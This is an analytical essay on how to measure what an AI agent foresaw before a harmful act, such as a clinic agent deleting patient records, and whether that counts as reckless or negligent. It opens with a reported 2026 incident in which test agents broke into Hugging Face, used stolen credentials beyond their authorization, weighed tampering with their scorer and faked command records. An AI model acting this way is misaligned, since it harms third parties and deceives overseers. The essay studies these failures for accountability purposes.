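In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking a test that required them to exploit weaknesses in software, and many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. A report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines what the agents wrote as they worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning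 and collaboration*, 2026). METR had about 1,300 records with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files.

Most of the agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face. Of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the test would score them or in reaching the scoring system. In that respect, the case resembles the clinic's, where any harm would be a side effect of pursuing another goal.

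Many agents' reasoning clearly shows they knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised this too but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to METR, ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One exception was an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent noticed that a stolen key would let it restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using, and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

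Knowing that an act is forbidden is different from expecting it to hurt someone. An agent might believe that it has no permission to enter a system but that looking around will do no damage, or it might have full permission and expect serious harm. The remark about authorisation is therefore strong evidence that the agent knew it was exceeding its instructions, but it doesn't establish any credence in harm. The agent with the stolen key comes closer to showing such a credence because it named specific things that could happen to other people's machines, though it didn't estimate how likely they were.

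Some agents did weigh probabilities when their own success was at stake. One considered tampering with the program that would score its work. It thought the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases, put the risk at perhaps more than 20%, and decided against it. However, in the excerpts that METR uses to explain why agents joined the attack, no agent estimates the chance of harm to Hugging Face or its users.

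That absence doesn't show that the agents never made such an estimate. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so the other examples are paraphrased. METR often searched for particular kinds of reasoning in samples of only 10 to 30 records. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and found that these readers made errors and tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. A search of the full records for predictions of harm to others would be much better evidence.

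### What a reasoning trace can prove

An agent's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before an action, can show that the agent represented a danger before it acted, rather than only in response to a later question. This is evidence that the agent was aware of the danger, at least in the functional sense.

How much a remark proves depends on what it says:

| Written before the command | What it supports |
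|---|---|
| "I don't have permission to delete this." | Awareness of a rule, but not of harm |
| "The folder is called patient_records." | Access to a sign of danger |
| "Deleting this could destroy the only copy." | Awareness of that harm, with no probability |
| "There is a 40% chance that this is the only copy." | A stated probability, which may differ from the agent's credence |

An omission from the written reasoning proves much less, because unmentioned evidence can still affect a model, as it did in Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster. The clinic's agent could likewise take the records into account without mentioning them.

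An agent's warning may have little effect on its decision. The agent might write the warning because its training rewards warnings, and then delete a folder as it would have done anyway. An investigator can test this by removing the warning from copies of the session and having the agent choose again. If it deletes the folder just as often, the warning probably had little effect, though the agent may still have been aware of the danger from other parts of the text.

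Shang and colleagues ran a broader version of this test by telling four models to give an action without a written thought. Across 150 scenarios, the overall rate of unsafe actions rose by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Writing a thought may therefore restrain some agents, but when there was no safe way to do the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely slightly less often without one.

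An agent's written reasoning may also be dishonest. In the Hugging Face case, many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained faked commands or results. METR saw little sign that the agents wanted to alter their reasoning, which the agents seemed to think the scoring system would not read. This makes their reasoning more credible, but an agent that expects someone to read its reasoning might write something different.

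### The measurement that is missing

Tang and colleagues asked whether an action was risky, Shang and colleagues graded remarks about risk, Zhao and colleagues found a signal for harmful requests, and METR looked for awareness and motives. None of these studies measures how likely an agent thought a particular harm was when it acted.

To measure this, the investigator could copy many simulated sessions just before the decision and, in some copies, ask the agent for the probability of a specified harm if it acts and if it doesn't. In other copies she would leave out the question, to see what the agent does when nothing has drawn its attention to the harm. Because the sessions are simulated, she could run each action and measure how often the harm occurs.

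She would also need to change likelihood and severity separately. If the specified harm is the permanent loss of the folder's contents, a genuine credence should respond as follows:

| Change to the session | Credence in the loss | Seriousness of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows a recent backup | Falls | Stays the same |
| A technician reviews each deletion before it takes effect | Falls | Stays the same |
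| The folder holds old holiday photos instead of patient records | Stays the same | Falls |

AURA-Eval already contains similar changes. Some remove a human check, which makes a harm more likely to go through, and others expose more people to the harm, which makes it worse. In cases with no safe way to do the task, the average unsafe rate was 60% when oversight changed and 57% when scale changed. These rates don't show whether the agents misjudged the chance of harm or judged it correctly but gave it too little weight. Asking for the two probabilities in copies of the same items could start to separate these explanations.

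## What disagreement between measures means for foresight

The four ways of measuring the clinic agent's credence gave four different numbers. When losing the records is 9 times as bad as freeing the space is good, deletion is justified only if the chance of loss is at most 0.10. The expected value of deleting the folder is then 1 − 10p, where p is the credence:

| Measure | Credence in the loss | Expected value of deleting | Verdict on the deletion |
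|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-implied credence | At most 0.01 | At least 0.9 | Reasonable |
| Stated confidence | 0.05 | 0.5 | Reasonable |
| Token probability | 0.18 | −0.8 | Apparently reckless |
| Probe readout | 0.40 | −3.0 | Apparently reckless |

Averaging the readings gives 0.16, but the average is meaningful only if all four are noisy measurements of one state, and they may well not be. The investigator needs a rule for deciding which reading, if any, shows what the agent foresaw.

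The choice of measure matters less if the agent could easily have looked for a backup. If checking reduces the payoff by 0.1, it still beats immediate deletion for any credence above about 0.011, so even a credence of 5% made it unreasonable to delete the folder without checking. The agent would still have an excuse only if its credence were the choice-implied figure. Unless otherwise stated, the agent in the cases below couldn't check.

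### Counting what the agent would say

One rule is to take the agent at its word, which gives 0.05. This is how we usually find out what people think.

Developers can change what an agent says without changing what it does. If an agent that states a 5% risk counts as careful and one that states 40% counts as reckless, the easiest way to avoid building reckless agents is to train them to say 5%. The agents would still delete the same folders and lose the same records. Herrmann and Levinstein have a similar worry about models that interview job candidates. Such a model might use race or gender in its recommendations while giving unrelated reasons for them.

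A defender could count only statements that change with evidence about backups and not with irrelevant pressure, such as urgency. An agent trained to say 5% about everything would fail that test, but one trained to divide every estimate by eight would pass, stating 5% when its credence was 40% and 10% when it was 80%. Comparing its statements with the outcomes would show that they were too low, but not whether the agent had misjudged the risk or understated it.

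A high stated probability of harm is more convincing than a low one, because a developer who wanted to make an agent look careful would have trained it not to write "40% chance that this is the only copy" just before a deletion. But an agent whose developers rewarded it for giving warnings might overstate risks.

### Reading the credence from the act

Another rule counts the credence that guides the agent's action. If the investigator infers that credence from the deletion alone, no agent can count as reckless. Deleting the folder at a loss of L implies a credence of at most 1/(1 + L), which is also the highest credence at which deletion is justified, so every deletion would prove that the agent thought the risk acceptable. The excuse also gets stronger as the harm gets worse, because the inferred credence is at most 0.10 for a loss of 9 but at most 0.0001 for a loss of 9,999.

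The solution is to separate how much the loss matters from how much the agent cares about it. Comparing the deletion with the agent's choices under known risks can help. If the agent also deletes folders that have a 40% chance of being the only copy, according to a reliable log, then its deletion of the clinic's folder shows only that its credence was at most 0.40. This removes the excuse but doesn't prove that the agent was reckless.

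If the investigator instead looks inside the agent for the state that produced the deletion, an indifferent agent would still escape the rule. Suppose the agent expects the records to be lost and doesn't care. It would delete the folder even if its internal reading were steered from 0.40 down to 0.02. If a credence counts only when it makes a difference to the act, this agent had no relevant credence, although its conduct is worse than that of an agent that hesitated. The rule should require a state that *can* guide the agent's acts, even if it made no difference to this one.

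To test for such a state, the investigator can give the agent a task in which the records matter. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a standard test of which of two claims a person thinks more likely, in which she chooses between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. The investigator could adapt this by telling the agent that a disk is failing and that there is room to save only one of two folders, either the clinic's or an equally important one that, according to a reliable record, has a 10% chance of being the only copy.

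If the agent saves the clinic's folder, it is treating the risk to that folder as greater than 10%, even if it says 5%. If steering the internal state so that its reading falls from 0.40 to 0.02 makes the agent save the other folder instead, that state can guide its choices. She still needs to check that the same state was present before the original deletion, because the new task draws attention to the risk.

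### Counting whatever the activations encode

Counting the probe readout of 0.40 as the agent's credence would make foresight harder to conceal, since an agent would have to change its activations as well as its words. But activations can encode much more than an agent can use. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with one that has the same listings sorted by number. In the early 1980s, hackers prized the second kind because they could use it to find out at once who had a given number, instead of searching hundreds of pages of an ordinary phone book. Similarly, a probe may make it easy to find information that the agent could not practically use.

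The activations also carry information from the text the agent has just read. If that text includes the log from which a long calculation is needed to tell whether a backup exists, a probe powerful enough to do the calculation could predict whether the records would be lost. This rule would then count the agent as having foreseen the result, even though the agent never did the calculation.

Counting only simple probes, such as the investigator's logistic one, would rule out the calculation. But a simple probe can still detect information that the agent doesn't use in its decisions, and its readout would still depend on which training cases the investigator chose. Changing the proportion of harmful cases moved the readout from 0.40 to 0.03.

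Encoded information seems more useful for judging the developers. If they could easily have run a probe that would have flagged the folder, failing to run it may be negligent, whatever the agent foresaw.

### Whether awareness must be conscious

These problems suggest counting only states that are both available to the agent and able to guide its actions. Philosophers have debated a similar requirement for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls a belief or credence *occurrent* if the person is consciously thinking, considering or feeling it. A *dispositional* one is not currently in her mind but would come to mind under certain conditions.

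Michael Zimmerman argues that only occurrent beliefs, those a person is currently thinking of, make someone culpable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that a belief that an act is wrong makes someone culpable only if it plays a role in his reason for acting. Someone who isn't thinking of a belief can't intend to follow or ignore it, so he can't act on it or despite it, and it plays no role in his reason for acting.

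Rik Peels replies that beliefs can play that role without being consciously in mind. Someone might go to the park because she consciously wants a break from work. Her beliefs that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there can be among her reasons too, even if she isn't thinking about them.

Zimmerman's critics add that, on his view, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. His view also has trouble with forgetting, since a babysitter who is told about a child's allergy, forgets it and serves the wrong food seems to be to blame. Douglas Husak, who has written about forgetting and criminal liability, is among those who think a dormant belief can be enough. If he is right, the babysitter was in a sense aware of the danger, and was closer to being reckless than we might think from hearing that she forgot.

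An agent can be in a similar position. Suppose it reads at the start of a session that the folder holds the clinic's only records, runs 200 commands, and then deletes the folder without mentioning the records. If someone had asked about them just before the deletion, it would have answered correctly at once. On Zimmerman's view, the agent acted in ignorance, while Husak and Peels could say it was aware of the danger.

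Neil Levy takes a position between these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he counts information if the agent can retrieve it "effortlessly and easily" for use in reasoning. This seems the most workable position for AI agents because the investigator can test it. She can stop copies of the session just before the deletion and ask a neutral question, such as what the folder contains. If the agent immediately answers that the folder holds the only copy of the records, the information was available. If it reaches that answer only after pages of reasoning, the information probably wasn't available in Levy's sense. The test doesn't show whether the agent was considering the information when it acted.

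In the clinic case, the choice between 0.05 and 0.40 under this rule depends on whether the agent can access and use the state behind the 0.40. If the agent can easily retrieve that state and use it to guide its choices, the stated 0.05 doesn't excuse the deletion. If it can neither report nor use that state, the stated 0.05 may be a better guide to what it foresaw.

A state that can guide action but that the agent can't report is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Susan, whose libertarian friends keep telling her she has no duty to pay taxes. She doesn't find their arguments convincing, but she wants to fit in and consciously concludes that she needn't pay. Unconsciously, she still believes that not paying is wrong. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that this unconscious awareness is enough to make her blameworthy. On his view, an agent that sincerely states a 5% credence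 in harm could still be reckless if a much higher unreported credence was shaping what it did.

### Responsibility without awareness

George Sher argues in his 2009 book *Who Knew?* that people can be responsible for risks they never noticed. He rejects what he calls the searchlight view, which holds that a person's responsibility extends only as far as her awareness of what she is doing. Kimberly Ferzan describes one of his cases in her review for Jotwell. Alessandra goes into a school to collect her children and leaves her dog in a hot car. Problems with the children distract her, and she forgets the dog. Hours later it is unconscious. Sher thinks we are right to blame her.

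For Sher, it isn't enough that Alessandra should have remembered, because that only adds another standard she unknowingly failed to meet and doesn't explain what connects the failure to her. Neal Tognazzini's review *Who Knew?*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out Sher's fuller condition. A person who doesn't realise that an act is wrong is responsible for its wrongness if she had evidence that it was wrong, her failure to recognise this fell below some applicable standard, and the failure came from her own attitudes, dispositions and traits. The standard requires her to recognise only what she was capable of recognising.

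Sher's condition gives a plausible account of when an agent is negligent. Suppose the clinic's folder is called "patient_records". If an agent overlooks the name because training gave it a strong tendency to finish tasks quickly, its failure comes from something like a trait of its own. But if the program that runs the agent cut off the file list before the name appeared, the agent lacked that evidence, and its traits did not cause the mistake.

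Ferzan is not persuaded that the law should punish people like Alessandra. Someone whose attention is elsewhere can't control whether she notices a risk, except indirectly, by arranging reminders beforehand. People also forget and underestimate risks all the time, and Ferzan doesn't think these lapses show a moral defect.

Sifferd, in *Unconscious Mens Rea*, points out that criminal law routinely holds people responsible for harm caused by states they weren't conscious of in Levy's sense. If Levy is right, many people convicted of negligence are not morally responsible. An AI agent may have some of the indirect control Ferzan mentions, since it can write itself a note not to delete patient files. But that helps only if it had some reason to write the note.

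Tognazzini worries instead that "responsible" can mean several things. In another of Sher's cases, a ferry pilot daydreams and hits some rocks. We might be asking whether he should lose his licence or whether the accident should affect our friendship with him, and the answers may depend on different kinds of awareness. Similarly, the clinic mainly needs to know how often the agent destroys records to decide whether to stop using it, but what the agent foresaw matters more for deciding whether its conduct was reckless.

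### Information available for one task and not another

Both Levy's test and Sher's condition become complicated when an agent can use the same information in one situation but not in another. Elga and Rayo give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows her, Jack immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. If we say simply that he believes she lives there, or that he doesn't, we wrongly predict one of his answers.

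Elga and Rayo describe such *fragmented* minds with an *access table*, which lists the information a person can immediately use in each kind of situation. One for the clinic's agent might look like this:

| Situation | Information the agent can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether deleting unchecked files is dangerous | It can destroy the only copy |
| Someone asks what the folder contains | It contains patient records |
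| The agent is choosing a command to free space | The folder is the largest on the disk |

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each row its own set of credences. On their account, the agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for its present situation. If its credence in losing the records is 0.40 when someone asks about them but 0.02 when it is choosing a command, deleting the folder is rational, because the 0.02 credence applies when it acts.

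It doesn't follow that the agent failed to foresee the loss. Elga and Rayo treat belief and confidence as features of the whole table. Someone trying to think of an English word ending in "MT" may fail to find "dreamt", although she is highly confident that it is a word and knows how to spell it. They also deny that having the information in one row is enough for belief. For them, we can appropriately say that someone with a fragmented mind believes a claim only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we normally associate with that belief.

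This gives a reasonable way to separate two cases at the clinic. If the agent says that the records are irreplaceable only when someone asks it directly, it probably lacked foresight. If it avoids overwriting the folder, copies it before moving it and warns other agents about it, it mostly behaves as we would expect if it believed that the records matter and could be lost. If it then fails to use that information in one command, the failure looks more like forgetting than a lack of foresight.

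The choice of rows can bring back the excuse problem. If the investigator gives "deleting this folder" its own row and fills it in by looking at the deletion, she will again find a low credence. Elga and Rayo recognise that rows can be too narrow to explain anything, and they want rows that account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible and still give a fairly systematic description. At the clinic, one row could cover all the agent's decisions about files during the clean-up. The agent's care in moving the folder would then count as evidence about its credence when it deleted the folder.

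Access tables don't specify the mechanism that makes information available, so they can describe people and neural networks in the same terms. They are also simplified. Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but still crudely simplified, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes them from another approach to limited access to information. At the clinic, an access table would show that the agent did not use what it knew about the records, but it would not explain why.

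### When the agent avoids finding out

When an agent avoids information it could have used, its reason for doing so matters. Holly Smith uses the term *benighting act* for an act that leaves someone unaware that what she does later is wrong. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who leaves her training for ten minutes to smoke and misses the special procedure for reviving infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool, performs the ordinary procedure, and the infant dies. Anne didn't know that she was using the wrong procedure, but she knew when she left the training that she might miss something important.

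The clinic's agent would be in a similar position if it saw a log called "backups", wrote "opening this may give me a reason to stop", and deleted the folder without opening the log. Its credence in losing the records might still be only 0.05. But opening a log takes almost no effort, so skipping that check would be unjustified even at that credence. The remark also shows that the agent had considered the possibility of losing the records. This supports a finding of recklessness, and perhaps of knowledge under the Code if the agent thought it highly probable that the folder was the only copy.

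According to Zimmerman and others, ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to something the person did while fully aware that it was wrong. An agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones has little history to examine, so an investigator who finds no such act in the session will usually have to look to the developers and users. For example, if developers trained the agent never to consider data loss, the act that caused its ignorance was theirs.

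Criminal law sometimes treats a person as reckless because of what he did earlier. Courts often do this when a defendant voluntarily got too drunk to notice a risk, although Husak (2021), in *Intoxicants and Culpability*, notes that English-speaking jurisdictions differ widely on intoxication. The comparison fits poorly when developers removed an agent's awareness of a risk, because the agent didn't choose its training.

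### Treating the credence as an interval

The investigator might avoid choosing a measure by saying that the agent's credence was between 0.01 and 0.40. That range includes the threshold of 0.10, and the expected value of deletion falls from 0.9 to −3.0 across it, so the agent may have been reasonable or reckless.

An interval may misrepresent an agent whose beliefs vary with the situation. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups. When she helps a police artist draw the criminal, she just as confidently produces a fat face with no beard. If she were uncertain about the beard, we would expect her to hesitate, but she doesn't. The clinic's agent might also act with complete confidence in each situation, even though its readings differ between them.

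Another problem is that adding a measure can widen the interval but never narrow it. A defender of the agent could add an unreliable measure that gives 0.001, and an accuser could add one that gives 0.90. The rule works only if the investigator first excludes measures that don't respond properly to evidence.

An interval is more useful for stating how uncertain the investigator is. She could require the whole interval to be above 0.10 before calling the deletion reckless, which would be a sensible precaution when an accusation is serious. By that standard, she couldn't establish recklessness from the four readings.

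Sometimes the agent's own credence may be imprecise. Elga and Rayo allow for this by letting a row contain a set of probabilities. An agent that asks for help or repeatedly changes its plan might be showing signs of such imprecision. Imprecision would not necessarily excuse the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Alexander Guerrero's argument that people should hold back when they are unsure how much harm their actions might do. An agent that realises it has no good idea whether the records will survive, and deletes them anyway, may be reckless because of that uncertainty.

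### Denying that there is a credence

The remaining rule treats the disagreement as a sign that the agent has no credence in the harm. Keeling and Street point out that if language models have no credences, every claim about how confident they are rests on a false assumption. It would then be equally wrong to say that the agent's credence was 0.05 or 0.40.

Disagreement between measures is weak evidence that there is nothing to measure. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with surgically separated brain hemispheres. Shown a chicken on the left and a shovel on the right, he says he sees a shovel. When someone asks him to hand over an object like the one he sees, he picks up a toy chicken. We would be wrong to conclude that he saw nothing. A sceptic can fairly reply that we already have good reasons to think people have perceptions and beliefs, but whether we have such reasons for language models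 is part of the dispute.

Under the rule, an agent whose answers are very inconsistent could never be reckless. This would be a serious problem if blaming the agent were the only way to hold anyone responsible, because developers could then benefit from building erratic agents. But people who give an erratic agent access to patient records can be to blame for doing so, whether or not the agent has credences.

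If we deny that the agent has credences, we would normally have to deny that it was negligent too. We say that someone should have been aware of a risk only if she could have been. A system that can't be aware of anything has not failed to meet that standard, though its developers may have.

A sceptic might deny that models have credences but allow that they have states that resemble credences in some ways. Keeling and Street call such states "schmedences" and say that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean real credences, not schmedences. The difference in name may not matter much for judging recklessness. If the state responds to evidence about harm and can guide the agent's actions, it has the features that make credence relevant to blame.

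### Who holds the credence

So far, "the agent" has meant a single thing, but an AI system can include a role it has been told to play, a network that produces its words, and a separate model that checks its commands. We have to infer whose credence counts from the accounts above.

Suppose the model's instructions are to act as a technician who trusts the backup system. The technician's credence that the records will be lost is 0.02, while a probe on the network gives 0.40. An actor may play a character who thinks a gun is empty. If the actor suspects that it is loaded and fires it at someone anyway, his own suspicion counts, because the shooting is real. The same should hold for the network if the state behind the 0.40 can still guide its commands while it plays the role. If the role makes that information unavailable, whoever wrote the instructions may be responsible for the network's ignorance.

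The same network may also be running thousands of sessions at once, and one of them may contain information that this brand of backup software often fails. If that information never reaches the clinic's session, it gives the network no foresight there. The credence that counts is the one in the computation that led to the deletion, which fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session might be a separate agent.

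If a checking model puts the risk at 0.40, whether the agent had that information depends on where the warning went. An agent that read the warning and ignored it had the information. If the warning went into a file that the agent never saw, the agent didn't have it, and the fault may lie with whoever designed the system. If the checker could block commands and let this one through, its approval is a separate act from the agent's.

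One could instead treat the agent and the checker as parts of a single system, as we do when we say that a company knows something. That seems reasonable when information normally passes between them. Otherwise, we would be combining one model's estimate with another model's act and calling the system reckless when neither model was.

### Patterns of disagreement

The table's verdicts are based on the legal definitions, Sher's condition, and the rule that a state must be available to the agent and able to guide its acts. They are inferences, not settled law, and they assume that the risk was unjustified and the departure from proper conduct was gross. They also assume that the agent can be responsible, which requires both awareness and enough control over its acts. If AI agents can't be responsible, the answer is "neither" in every row, and only the people involved can be reckless or negligent.

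| Pattern | At the clinic | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and ignored | The agent writes "40% chance that this is the only copy" and deletes the folder | Recklessness |
| Understated but available | It says 5%, but can readily retrieve and use a much higher estimate | Recklessness |
| Suspected and avoided | It leaves the backup log unopened in case it finds a reason to stop | Recklessness |
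| Known but forgotten | It read 200 commands earlier that this was the only copy, and no longer considers it | Recklessness if a dormant belief is enough, otherwise negligence |
| Able to guide, but not reportable | It avoids overwriting the folder but can't say why, then deletes it | Recklessness if unconscious awareness is enough, otherwise negligence |
| Recognised only afterwards | It overlooked the file names and sees the danger when asked | Negligence |
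| Encoded, but neither reportable nor able to guide | A probe reads 0.40, but the agent can't use the information for anything | Neither, unless it missed other evidence that it could have recognised |
| Known only to another model | A checker estimates 0.40 and the agent never receives the warning | Neither for the agent |
| Choices ignore both stakes and known risks | It deletes every folder, with no other sign that it noticed any danger | Neither, without further evidence |
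| Readings change with irrelevant wording | Its answers range from 0.02 to 0.60 | Neither, without further evidence |
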